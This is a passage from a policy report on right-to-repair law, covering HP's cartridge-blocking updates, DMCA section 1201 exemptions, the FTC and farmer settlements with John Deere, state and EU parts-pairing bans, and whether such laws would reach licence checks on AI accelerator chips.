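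American customers also sued over the 2016 blocking. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represented them, noted that HP had said it might release similar updates in the future. In November 2020 an update turned Dynamic Security on, or back on, in some models. Two businesses filed a class action the following month, and their complaint compared the updates to malware, according to RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement*.

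That case ended in a 2025 settlement in which HP admitted no wrongdoing. According to Slashdot's *HP Escapes Customer Payouts in Printer-Bricking Lawsuit Settlement*, HP agreed to pay $5,000 to each of three plaintiffs and $725,000 in legal fees, but nothing to other customers. Owners of models on an agreed list gained the right to decline updates that contain Dynamic Security. Murrell put the cost of earlier cases at a few million dollars, which had not persuaded HP to end the practice.

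In 2026 the settlement still protects only owners of the listed models. HP can keep using updates to block cartridges in its other printers, as long as it tells customers about the feature. Disclosure helps people choosing a printer but does little for those who already own one.

### Section 1201 and the missing tool

Static Control won partly because Lexmark's program was easy to read. But many manufacturers encrypt their software or protect it with a password, and section 1201 can then apply to people who get past the lock. Two of its bans matter for repair. The first prohibits circumventing (getting past) a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The second prohibits making, importing, supplying or otherwise trafficking in tools for doing so. The second ban covers a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial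 use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention.

The first ban can apply to people who copy nothing illegally. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains that liability under copyright law depends on what someone did with a work, while liability under section 1201 can also depend on whether they broke a lock to reach it. A technician who breaks a lock to read a machine's fault codes may break the law even if the repair itself is legal.

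Congress added a safety valve. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions, on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is probably hindering lawful uses. The Federal Register (2024) contains the current set, several of which concern repair or supplies:

| Equipment | What the owner may break a lock to do | Limits |
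|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | Diagnose, maintain or repair | On game consoles, only the optical drive, and the repairer must restore the lock |
| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Diagnose, repair or lawfully modify | Not programs reached through a separate subscription |
| Food equipment in shops and restaurants | Diagnose, maintain or repair | Not to gain access to other copyrighted works |
| Medical devices | Diagnose, maintain or repair | Only lawfully acquired devices |
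| 3D printers | Use another company's material | Not to gain access to design files or proprietary data |

The 3D-printing exemption in the last row comes closest to a rule for ink cartridges. Its supporters reported that the range of other companies' 3D-printing materials had grown since the previous round, partly because suppliers no longer feared section 1201. The current list has no equivalent exemption for ink.

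These exemptions lift only the ban on breaking a lock, and the ban on supplying tools stays in force. For example, an owner may now break the lock that pairs an Xbox One with its disc drive in order to fit a replacement, as long as the lock is back in place afterwards. But doing so requires software that few owners could write, and anyone who sells it or gives it away risks breaking the ban on tools. That ban also mentions services, so a repair shop that breaks locks for its customers may be taking a risk too.

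The law has a permanent exception for tools whose sole purpose is to make an independently written program work with another program. In the Lexmark case, the appeals court thought Static Control could probably rely on this exception because its chip also ran Static Control's own software. The exception is less likely to help someone swapping one genuine part for another, since that repair may involve no new program.

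State repair laws can require a manufacturer to provide tools, but they cannot solve this problem by themselves. *Fighting for the Right to Repair*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes law professor Aaron Perzanowski warning that state law cannot overcome federal copyright barriers.

### The exemptions under review in late 2026

A new round of exemptions is under way, with renewals to run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and announced on 28 October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing all but the one for medical device repair. Opponents of that exemption raised serious enough objections that its supporters must now make their case again with fresh evidence. This does not end the exemption, and the Office may still recommend it.

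The Office sorted the contested renewal and the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including one for repair. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027; supporters then have until 22 March to reply. The Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), written for repair shops, listed the consumer-device exemption among those due for renewal. The round cannot legalise the sale of repair tools, because Congress gave the Librarian power over the first ban only.

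### Would section 1201 protect a licence check in an AI chip?

No court has ruled on the kind of licence check Petrie described, so any answer is an inference from the wording of the law and the Lexmark case.

Copyright would almost certainly cover an AI chip's firmware, which is far longer and more complex than a 55-byte toner program. It is less clear whether the licence check controls access to the firmware or only stops the chip from computing. If an owner could read the firmware without a licence, the reasoning in the Lexmark case suggests that section 1201 would not apply. Signing the firmware would not change this, because a signature does not hide a program's contents. Encrypting it would give the manufacturer a much better argument, though the owner could still reply that the firmware only operates a machine, and that defeating a usage limit is different from reading the code.

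This law would be harder still to apply to a check built into the chip's circuits. Someone who physically disabled the checking circuits in Petrie's 2025 design might never access a copyrighted program. The law also defines an access control as something that requires information or a process to be applied "with the authority of the copyright owner". If a regulator issued the licences and the manufacturer owned the firmware, a court would have to decide whether the regulator's approval counted as the manufacturer's.

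If section 1201 did apply, the existing repair exemptions would probably not help, because a data-centre chip is not a consumer device. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a broad exemption for commercial and industrial equipment, although the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission had supported it. The Office thought the evidence showed enough harm only for food equipment.

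The word "repair" is also a problem, because the consumer exemption defines it as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. A chip that stops when its licence expires is working as designed, so removing the licence check looks more like modification. An owner would have a slightly better argument if the manufacturer had added the check in a firmware update after the sale, but the manufacturer could call the update an authorised change. The exemption for good-faith security research seems more promising, since it covers computer programs on any lawfully acquired device and would let researchers look for flaws in the lock.

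Section 1201 would probably do little to stop smugglers, who are already breaking export law and often operate beyond the reach of American courts. It would matter more to people in the United States with lawful chips, such as a refurbisher with used accelerators whose licences had expired. A government that wanted to punish tampering with chip licences could pass a law specifically against it, with exceptions for repair and research. That would be clearer than relying on a copyright statute, and it would not give manufacturers a new reason to encrypt their firmware.

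## John Deere tractors and the repair software only dealers had

A farmer may legally break a software lock on a tractor to repair it, but section 1201 still bans the sale of tools for doing so. A farmer with the manufacturer's own repair software would not need such tools. Deere & Company developed its repair software around 1999 but supplied the full version only to its authorised dealers for the next quarter of a century.

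### From fault code to working machine

A large Deere tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that monitor and control its functions. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states filed against Deere, there were 6.3 million ECUs on Deere farm equipment in the United States.

When a fault lasts long enough, the machine produces a fault code, and some faults also cut its power. For example, a diesel tractor that runs too low on the exhaust fluid it uses to reduce pollution can go into "limp mode". PIRG's *Service Obstructor* (2023) reports that some farmers then had to wait hours or even weeks for a dealer's technician. PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, compared the dealers' software with the version Deere sold to customers. For one code, dealers could read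 that the fluid-level signal was slightly low, but the customer version hid that explanation.

Once physically fitted, a new ECU still needs a file that Deere has prepared for the machine, as do some of the sensors and valves that work with it. A dealer's technician connects a program called Service ADVISOR to the machine, downloads the file from Deere's server and installs it. The FTC calls this step reprogramming and notes that people sometimes call it parts pairing. The technician can't alter the file or see its source code, so the step requires access to Deere's software but little knowledge of programming.

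Jared Wilson, who grows corn and soybeans in Missouri, lost four days of harvest in November 2022 when a combine stopped working. *Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement*, by Wilson's lawyers Musharbash, Larsen and Showalter (2026), describes what happened. The dealer's technician first blamed a sensor, then an electronic control unit (ECU), before identifying a faulty exhaust valve. The dealership had the valve in stock from the first day, but Wilson could not install it alone because the ECU had to be reprogrammed to work with it. Dry weather split the ripe soybean pods during the wait, and Wilson lost nearly $30,000 in crops. The wrong diagnoses probably caused some of the delay, though with the full software Wilson could at least have looked for the fault without waiting for the dealer.

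Farmers also had little warning about which repairs required a dealer. Across 14 equipment families, the FTC counted 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve, but just 185 of them, about 6%, came with a message telling the owner to contact one.

### Why Deere's promises did not end the dispute

In 2017 Deere released Customer Service ADVISOR for farm equipment. By 2025 it cost $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. It could not reprogram ECUs or open Deere's database of known problems and solutions, so a farmer who paid for it might find the fault and still need a dealer. The FTC quoted a Deere employee who predicted that nearly all customers would find the price prohibitive, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". Repair programs sold by Bosch and other companies could not reprogram Deere's ECUs either.

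In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum on repair with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' organisation. According to the FTC, Deere maintained that the memorandum required it to provide only the customer version of its repair software. PIRG ran its comparison that year and still found explanations missing. Deere cited the memorandum when it lobbied against state bills that would have required it to release the full tool.

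Deere announced wider access to repair tools on 14 January 2025, according to AgWeb's *FTC Files Right to Repair Lawsuit, John Deere Issues Statement*, and the FTC sued the company the next day. Deere's newer program, Operations Center PRO Service, lets owners reprogram ECUs. CropLife's *Smarter Repairs, Less Downtime* described a plan for PRO Service to replace the older customer version over about a year.

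Few people seem to use PRO Service. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quoted a WIRED reporter who found that it had about a thousand daily users a year after launch, for roughly 1.8 million machines. Most machines don't need a repair on any given day, so daily use understates how many owners have the program. But the reporter thought Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it.

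### The FTC's monopoly case

Farmers can buy tractors from other companies, so the FTC had to explain how Deere could have a monopoly over repairs. It defined two aftermarkets for Deere's large tractors and combines. The first was for tools that can carry out every repair, and Deere was the only supplier. The second was for "restricted repairs", which require such a tool, and Deere's dealers did all of them.

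The FTC argued that competition over new tractors did not protect owners in these aftermarkets. It alleged that Deere also dominated sales of new machines, and farmers alleged in their own lawsuit that its share was about 55% for large tractors and 63% for combines. Switching to another brand's machine can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and buyers cannot calculate lifetime repair costs in advance. A Deere witness stated that even the company kept no list of the fault codes a customer could resolve without a dealer.

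Deere's dealers are mostly independent businesses that keep the repair fees, but Deere profits from the parts they install. One executive explained that "if we get the machine in the shop we can control the parts". Dealers almost always used Deere's own parts, while farmers and independent mechanics used far fewer of them.

According to the FTC, farmers paid more for labour and parts, and lost time during planting and harvest. Dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024. An internal Deere analysis found only two states where independent mechanics charged, on average, as much as dealers or more.

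*John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reported that Deere called the suit baseless and denied that the way it distributed its tools was anticompetitive. Deere also argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he reasoned that the test is whether a company can control prices or exclude competitors, and that Deere decided who could do restricted repairs by deciding who got the tool. The ruling came before any trial, when a judge asks only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so it did not establish that Deere had broken the law.

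Deere had also defended its restrictions on environmental, safety and intellectual property grounds. The FTC called these concerns a pretext and quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". A reset tool does create a real risk that someone would keep running a machine with broken pollution controls. But the Environmental Protection Agency advised that any emissions repair tools Deere gave its dealers should also be available to owners and independent shops. The environmental argument is even weaker for pairing, because installing Deere's own unaltered file doesn't remove any pollution controls.

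### How much farmers overpaid

Farmers had brought their own class action against Deere in 2022. Their expert, the economist Russell Lamb, estimated that Deere's conduct had led to overcharges of $190.0 million to $387.3 million. He used a "yardstick" model, which compares the prices customers paid with prices in a similar market without the alleged restriction and treats the difference as the overcharge. Lamb also found that Deere had substantial market power and a financial incentive to use it against competing repairers, according to DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026).

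The estimate has several weaknesses. Lamb was working for the plaintiffs, and the parties settled before a trial could test the model. Any yardstick estimate depends on how similar the comparison market is. The top of Lamb's range is also twice the bottom. Wilson, who read the report, understood it to cover only labour. If so, it leaves out inflated prices for parts, travel costs and lost crops.

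Lost crops may be the largest of these. PIRG put the annual cost of repair restrictions at $4.2 billion, including $3 billion for harvests lost while tractors stood idle. That figure covers all manufacturers, so it isn't directly comparable with Lamb's. Musharbash and colleagues accepted that nobody could simply multiply it by Deere's market share. A tractor that breaks down at harvest will also lose some working time no matter who repairs it.

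### The July 2026 settlement

The FTC and the five states settled with Deere on 8 July 2026. Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It agreed to pay the states $1 million towards their costs, but the settlement gives farmers no money. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) sets out the terms.

| Term | What Deere must do | Main limit |
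|---|---|---|
| Equivalent repair resources | Offer owners and independent repairers the same capabilities as its dealers | Several functions are not due until 31 December 2026 |
| Pairing of new parts | Let them replace ECUs and install the software | For some engines, another company must agree first |
| Emissions shutdowns | Let them return a machine to full operation | Only in connection with a repair |
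| "Fair and reasonable terms" | Take seven factors into account in its prices | No maximum price |
| Future tools | Offer them once more than half of its US dealer locations have them | Deere can withhold tools that fewer locations have |
| No retaliation | Instruct dealers not to punish people who do their own repairs | Dealers may still consider distance, creditworthiness and legal compliance |
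| Supervision | Report to the FTC and the states for ten years | The ten years begin when the judge signs |

The order lets more people pair parts but leaves the lock in place. Deere will still supply the files and check who is using its software. By the end of 2026 the tools must work offline, which should help on farms with poor internet connections. Owners and independent repairers will be able to disable electronic locks and immobilisers when a repair requires it. Because thieves could misuse this function, Deere may require independent repairers to get the owner's consent, provided it doesn't make consent unreasonably hard to obtain.

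The exception for engines covers those that an unnamed manufacturer supplies for a limited number of Deere models. Deere must use its "reasonable best efforts" to get the manufacturer's approval for reprogramming and some other functions. The manufacturer doesn't have to agree, so owners of those machines could wait indefinitely.

The price rule is a response to what happened with Customer Service ADVISOR. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained that the rule should stop Deere from offering a tool at a price few farmers could pay. Deere must consider what owners and repairers can afford, what dealers pay, its own costs, other manufacturers' prices, how it distributes the tool, how much people use it, and inflation. The order does not assign weights to these factors, but Deere must explain to the FTC and the states how it arrived at each price. Other manufacturers'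 prices may be a poor benchmark, since the FTC alleged that Deere's competitors generally follow its price rises on large equipment.

According to Ferguson, once more than half of dealer locations have a tool, it is past the pilot stage and likely to affect competition. Deere could in theory keep a new tool just below that threshold for years, and hundreds of dealerships would still have it. But it would have to deny the tool to the other half of its dealers, so this loophole would be expensive to exploit.

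Retaliation matters because a farmer who stops paying a dealer for repairs may still need that dealer for parts, equipment or finance. The dealers are not defendants in the case, so the order requires Deere to send them the instruction and report any complaints that they have retaliated.

Deere must file reports every 60 days until all the tools are available, and then once a year. The FTC and the states can inspect its records and ask the court to extend the order if Deere violates it. Still, Deere doesn't consider a machine to be at the end of its life until after 20 years, so a combine bought in 2026 could easily outlast the order.

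FTC staff noted when announcing the settlement that such an order has the force of law only once the judge signs it. Johnston had not signed it when Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* covered the case in August 2026, and no later report of a signature has appeared. Deere has promised to comply in the meantime. But its deadlines for writing to owners and dealers start when the court enters the order, so some farmers may not yet know what they can ask for.

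The National Farmers Union welcomed the deal but still wants a permanent national law covering every brand, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers*.

### The farmers' $99 million settlement

Deere had already settled the class action in April 2026, for $99 million and ten years of access to repair tools. The class covers more than 200,000 people and businesses that paid Deere's dealers to repair large farm equipment between 10 January 2018 and 18 May 2026. The National Agricultural Law Center pointed out that claimants don't need to still own the machines. Each claimant's share depends on how many hours of dealer labour their repairs took.

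Three days after DTN reported the deal, Johnston asked whether it left anything for the FTC's suit to accomplish, according to Koenig's *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal* (2026). 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* later called the FTC's order far better than the class settlement, which it described as highly controversial. Since then, the farmers' lawyers and Deere have narrowed the gap by agreeing that both settlements cover the same repair resources. The FTC's order still has an advantage because government agencies will monitor and enforce it.

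Wilson was a named plaintiff in the class action but opposed the deal, and the class's lawyers removed him as a representative. His objection is mainly about money. The class's lawyers calculated that $99 million was 26% to 53% of the overcharge. Wilson's lawyers put the recovery at 4.1% to 13.9%, because they subtracted fees and costs and compared the remainder with three times the overcharge, which antitrust law awards to plaintiffs who win. The first figure includes money that farmers will never receive, while the second is based on what they would have won at trial, where victory was far from certain.

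The class's lawyers may ask for up to $45 million in fees, nearly half of the cash. They plan to justify this partly by the value of the repair access, estimated on the settlement's website at $293.9 million to $648 million (Koons, 2026, *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement*). Wilson's lawyers calculated an average payment of $240 to $395, but they assumed 200,000 valid claims, nearly the whole class. Payments will be larger if fewer people file.

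Farm Action objected in *John Deere Settlement* (2026) that farmers who remain in the class also give up claims over the price of parts, for which the settlement pays nothing. Farmers who do nothing lose the same rights and receive no payment. The dealer invoices that Wilson reviewed also present a practical difficulty, because they gave the total labour charge but not the hours.

Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval in May and again, with amendments, in August, finding "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness". Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reported that the judge refused Wilson's request to file more briefs, and noted that Wilson had hinted at misconduct by the class's lawyers without providing evidence. Johnston set deadlines of 4 December 2026 for objections and 31 December for claims, and scheduled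 a hearing on final approval for 19 January 2027.

### The machines taken from Melitopol

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and the machines' GPS equipment showed their location. According to Fylyppov and Lister in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, when the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

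The report of the lock relied on one unnamed contact in Melitopol and did not identify who sent the command. The broadcaster DW repeated it. The story is plausible because John Deere describes on its Connected Support page how dealers can remotely clear fault codes and send software to a customer's machine.

In Melitopol the lock protected the dealership whose machines had been stolen, much as Activation Lock protects the owner of a stolen iPhone. But the same command would presumably stop a combine that a farmer had paid for. Whether the dealer or Deere sent the command, the episode suggested that a manufacturer could disable its machines in another country. A foreign buyer has to trust the company not to do that and consider whether the company's home government could order it to.

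The locked machines still had some value. The contact thought the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and expected the harvesters to bring in some money as spare parts even if the bypass failed. A remote lock also works only if the command reaches the machine, so thieves who disconnected the antenna early enough might have avoided it. Petrie's expiring licences for AI chips would avoid this weakness.

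## Laws that restrict parts pairing, and whether they reach data centres

State repair laws cover whole classes of product and have no end date, whereas the FTC's order binds only Deere and lasts ten years. By July 2026, 13 states had passed some kind of repair law, according to *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Oregon, Colorado and Washington restrict parts pairing itself. If a manufacturer isn't allowed to build in a lock, owners don't need the unlocking tools that section 1201 keeps off the market.

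### Oregon's ban

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing as using software "to identify component parts through a unique identifier". That would include the harmless serial numbers in a Steam Deck's settings menu, but the law bans only three uses of pairing. A manufacturer may not use it to:

- stop or hinder an owner or independent repairer from installing a working part or getting it to function, even if the manufacturer has not approved the part;
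- reduce a device's functions or performance;
- show misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner cannot immediately dismiss.

A manufacturer would probably break the second rule if its phones turned off True Tone because of a swapped screen, but it could legally show an accurate notice that the owner could dismiss.

Oregon's ban on parts pairing covers products first made, and first sold or used in Oregon, after 1 January 2025. The rest of the law applies to phones from July 2021 onward and other electronics from July 2015 onward. Manufacturers must give owners and independent repairers the parts, manuals and tools that authorised repairers get. "Tools" includes software that pairs or calibrates a part. Manufacturers must provide this software free, whereas the Deere order sets no maximum price. Independent repairers need a recognised technical certificate to qualify.

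The definition of covered equipment sets a less obvious limit. It includes only products sold, used or supplied in the state at least a year after they were first manufactured and first sold there. On the most natural reading, a new phone model has no protection in its first year. The iPhone 18 Pro, a 2026 model with a paired camera, would fall outside the law until 2027.

Oregon's law exempts cars, medical devices, farm machinery, game consoles and electric toothbrushes. Manufacturers may still use pairing to limit a battery after a "thermal event", such as overheating. They also don't have to supply tools that would override an owner's anti-theft settings without that owner's permission, so the law doesn't restrict Activation Lock.

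Apple lobbied against the bill and defended pairing in public testimony, while Google endorsed it, according to Reinhart's *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law*. John Perry, who worked on secure repair at Apple, told legislators that the ban would force manufacturers to accept parts of unknown origin and so undermine security, safety and privacy. Like Apple's other security arguments, this one is strongest for fingerprint and face sensors, which Oregon's law does not exempt.

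### Colorado, Washington and Texas

Colorado's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) and Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) use nearly the same definition and the same three bans, for products that first appeared after 1 January 2026. Unlike Oregon's law, both let a manufacturer pair a standalone biometric sensor used for authentication, as long as it isn't bundled into a commonly replaced part such as a screen or keyboard. Without that condition, a company could put a fingerprint sensor in every screen and then pair the screens.

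Colorado's law also expressly allows pairing that records and displays a device's repair history. Its rule on warnings is stricter than those in Oregon and Washington, which ban misleading warnings only if the owner cannot dismiss them immediately. Colorado bans misleading warnings in general and specifically mentions persistent ones. Washington makes owners wait 180 days after a product's launch, while Colorado has no waiting period. If pairing disables the camera on a 2026 phone, the first test case could therefore come in Colorado.

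The repair chapter of Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since 1 September 2026, does not ban pairing. Manufacturers must make pairing tools available on fair terms within a year of a product's first sale in Texas, but they may require "remote authorization or an Internet connection" before anyone uses a part or tool. An independent shop can therefore get the same software as an authorised one and still need the manufacturer's approval for each repair.

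The Texas law has other exceptions. A manufacturer that does all repairs of a certain kind itself does not have to share the tools for them. Manufacturers also do not have to supply tools that would override an electronic security lock, and they can refund the original buyer's purchase price instead of helping with a repair.

The Tech Care Association reports that Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, requires unauthorised repair shops to tell customers in writing about used or non-original parts before a repair. The Kansas law applies only to equipment made for sale there from July 2027.

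### The European rules

The European Union's ecodesign regulation for smartphones and tablets, Regulation 2023/1670, has applied since 20 June 2025. It uses the term "serialised part" for a part that needs software pairing to work fully. Manufacturers may keep using such parts, but they must give professional repairers access to the software and firmware that make a replacement work, on non-discriminatory terms. Before giving that access, they may ask the phone's owner to notify them of the replacement and authorise it. This protects a repairer who buys a screen from the manufacturer, but unlike Oregon's law, the regulation does not expressly require the phone to accept another company's screen.

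The EU's repair directive (Directive 2024/1799) goes further. Since 31 July 2026, member states have had to bar manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to impede repairs. Manufacturers also may not obstruct independent repairers who use second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet product-safety and other legal requirements. The rule has an exception for "legitimate and objective factors", including the protection of intellectual property. Apple could cite security to justify pairing a face sensor, and HP could argue, less convincingly, that a cloned chip infringes its rights. Courts will have to decide how much the exception allows.

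The directive covers only products for which other EU laws already set repair requirements. These include phones, washing machines and televisions, as well as servers and data storage products. But the directive applies to goods that consumers buy, and EU consumer law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or business. A company that buys servers for a data centre therefore could not rely on it, even if a hobbyist who bought the same model for use at home could.

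An older ecodesign regulation, adopted in 2019, covers servers that businesses buy. It requires manufacturers to build many of them so that people can remove parts such as processors, memory and graphics cards for repair or reuse. The rule concerns only how parts are physically fastened, so a server with an easily removable graphics card would comply even if the card did not work in another server.

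### Who can enforce these laws

Only Oregon's attorney general can seek penalties under the act, and only after a consumer complains. The maximum is $1,000 for each day a violation continues, and penalties apply only to violations from July 2027, two and a half years after the ban took effect. A year-long violation would cost at most $365,000, very little for a large phone company. The attorney general can also ask for a court order to stop the violation, which would matter more.

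Washington's law also allows only the attorney general to enforce it (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report ESHB 1483*, 2025). Texas has the same restriction, so owners there cannot bring their own cases under its law. The Texas attorney general must give the company 30 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and promises in writing not to repeat it.

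Colorado is more open to private lawsuits. A breach of its repair law is a deceptive trade practice, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024). The state's Consumer Protection Act lets injured customers and businesses sue over such practices, but they must also show that the practice significantly affects the public, a condition the Colorado Supreme Court set out in *Rhino Linings v. Rocky Mountain Rhino Lining* (2003).

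Acme Revival, a Colorado company that connects customers with repair technicians online, filed three suits in August 2026. It believes it was the first in the state to sue under the new law. Waste Dive reported that the defendants were Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants and shops, Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras, and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital film equipment. Acme says it has received hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices, and that Toast did not respond when it asked for manuals, parts, tools and firmware. In its complaint, Acme called the matter "not an isolated private dispute", probably with the public-impact condition in mind.

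The suits concern withheld parts and information, so they won't determine what the pairing ban means. But Toast sells its payment terminals to restaurants, so if it argues that the law protects only consumers, the court's ruling on that point would also matter to data-centre owners.

Acme is an awkward plaintiff for a first case. In June 2025 Colorado's attorney general asked a bankruptcy court to deny debt relief to the company and its owner. The office's announcement of the suit, *Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers* (2025), called Acme a "bait-and-switch repair company". Denver7's *Jefferson County judge throws out 47 lawsuits filed by Acme Revival* covered suits Acme filed against its own customers over storage fees and unpaid diagnostic charges. Toast may have broken the law anyway, but a plaintiff with this history is less likely to get a broad and influential ruling.

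In Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026), Karl Bode had yet to see any state enforce its new right-to-repair law, though some of the laws were four or five years old. Gay Gordon-Byrne, who runs the advocacy group The Repair Association, told Waste Dive that repair lawsuits were common in other states with similar laws. Both could be right, since Bode was writing about enforcement by states, but Waste Dive's report named no cases. The lack of an enforcement record is less surprising for parts pairing, because Oregon cannot yet impose penalties and the Colorado and Washington bans cover only products that first appeared in 2026.

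### Does an AI accelerator count as covered equipment?

The Oregon and Washington laws cover products "generally used for personal, family or household purposes", which excludes accelerators built for data centres. Both laws also exclude products that have never been on retail sale to consumers.

The household test depends on the product, not the buyer. A gaming graphics card from a shop would pass it, and Washington's definition of an owner explicitly includes businesses, so a small company running AI models on new gaming cards might have some protection in Washington. The same company would have no protection in Texas, where the law covers only equipment sold to an individual for personal, family or household use. The Texas law also excludes much of the power equipment in a data centre and information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure.

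Colorado's definition of covered equipment includes any hardware product that depends on digital electronics and first appeared in the state on or after 1 July 2021, whether or not it is for household use. The state's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that supply "any individual, business, or other entity". Read literally, these definitions cover AI accelerators and the servers that hold them.

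A court would probably read the law's exemption for "industrial" and "utility" equipment as covering heavy machinery, because the phrase appears in a list with construction, mining, forestry and road-building equipment. The exemption would still be a manufacturer's best textual argument that the law doesn't cover data-centre servers. Separate exemptions for power distribution and energy storage would exclude a data centre's electrical systems but not its computers. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* also concluded that the law covers data-centre servers. iFixit campaigned for such laws, so the behaviour of the laws' opponents is better evidence.

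| Law | What it does about pairing | Does it cover a data-centre accelerator? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Bans three uses | No | Attorney general, with penalties from July 2027 |
| Washington | Bans three uses | No | Attorney general |
| Colorado | Bans three uses | Probably | Attorney general and, probably, injured businesses |
| Texas | Requires access to tools, allows remote approval | No | Attorney general |
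| EU smartphone regulation | Requires access to pairing software | No | National authorities |
| EU repair directive | Bans unjustified software barriers | Only if a consumer bought the server | Depends on national law |

Minnesota's 2023 repair law also covers data-centre equipment, according to iFixit. However, the law has an exception for critical infrastructure and does not define the term, so manufacturers could argue that the exception applies to data-centre equipment.

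### Attempts to take data-centre equipment out of Colorado's law

Since 2024, companies and legislators have tried several times to narrow Colorado's law, and one attempt succeeded. *Exempting Quantum Computing Equipment Right to Repair* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) describes an act that removed quantum computers and some quantum sensors from the law. Households don't own quantum computers, so the exemption would have been almost pointless if the law covered only household products. For sensors, the wording excludes the semiconductor band gap, a quantum effect on which all conventional chips depend, so that makers of ordinary electronics can't use the exemption.

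A second bill in 2025 would have exempted information technology equipment for critical infrastructure if manufacturers sold it only through business contracts. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists the bill's introduction on 2 May and its last step, in a House committee, on 6 May. The bill did not become law, and its supporters tried again in 2026.

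Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-090* passed the state Senate in April 2026. It used the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The attorney general would have considered whether equipment was intended for critical infrastructure, and whether its maker sold it under contracts with businesses or governments and did not normally sell it at retail.

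Most AI accelerators would easily meet the second condition. The first is less certain, because the loss of one company's training cluster might not debilitate anything. But federal policy recognises 16 categories of critical infrastructure, and the Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails* noted that they include communications and information technology. The bill also presumed equipment exempt while the attorney general reviewed it, so a slow review would have favoured the manufacturer. Only the manufacturer had a right to appeal.

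iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* argued that manufacturers could describe almost any router or server as part of critical infrastructure, and named Cisco, which sells networking equipment, as the exemption's most prominent supporter. There is a reasonable security case for some limit. Repair tools for a hospital's or power company's network could help an intruder, and a manufacturer may want to know who has them. But the bill did not ask manufacturers to show that independent repair of a particular product was dangerous.

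A House committee heard from both sides on 27 April. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-090* (2026) lists Cisco and several technology trade groups in favour, and repairers, recyclers, security researchers and a small-business federation against. The committee voted 7–4 against sending the bill to the full House, then shelved it. Colorado's law therefore still covers business computing equipment in late 2026. Texas has a similar exemption, and the Kansas Legislature's *HB 2700*, as introduced, defined a category of critical-infrastructure equipment using the same federal wording.

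### What a data-centre owner in Colorado could claim

No court has applied the pairing ban to a chip licence, so only the ban's wording indicates how strong a claim would be. That depends heavily on whether anyone has replaced a part.

The law applies most clearly to a server that rejects a working accelerator taken from another server because the accelerator's serial number doesn't match. It bans manufacturers from using an identifier to stop a functional replacement part from working, whether or not they approved the part.

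The law is a little harder to apply to a replacement accelerator that starts only after a licence issuer approves it. The owner could argue that the licence check stops them from enabling a working part. The manufacturer could reply that the part will work as soon as the licence arrives, but the law also bans practices that "inhibit" an owner's ability to enable a part. A long wait or a refusal would strengthen the owner's case.

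An owner's claim is weakest when a chip that nobody has repaired or altered stops because its licence expired. The owner would have to rely on the ban on using pairing to reduce a device's performance, which doesn't mention replacement parts. Petrie's 2024 design fits the definition of pairing well, because it uses firmware to compare a device number with the one in the licence. But even if the numbers matched, the chip would stop because its allowance ran out. A court would also notice that the ban is part of a law about repair. Petrie's 2025 design puts the checks in the chip's circuits, so the chip's maker could argue that the design doesn't use software to identify anything.

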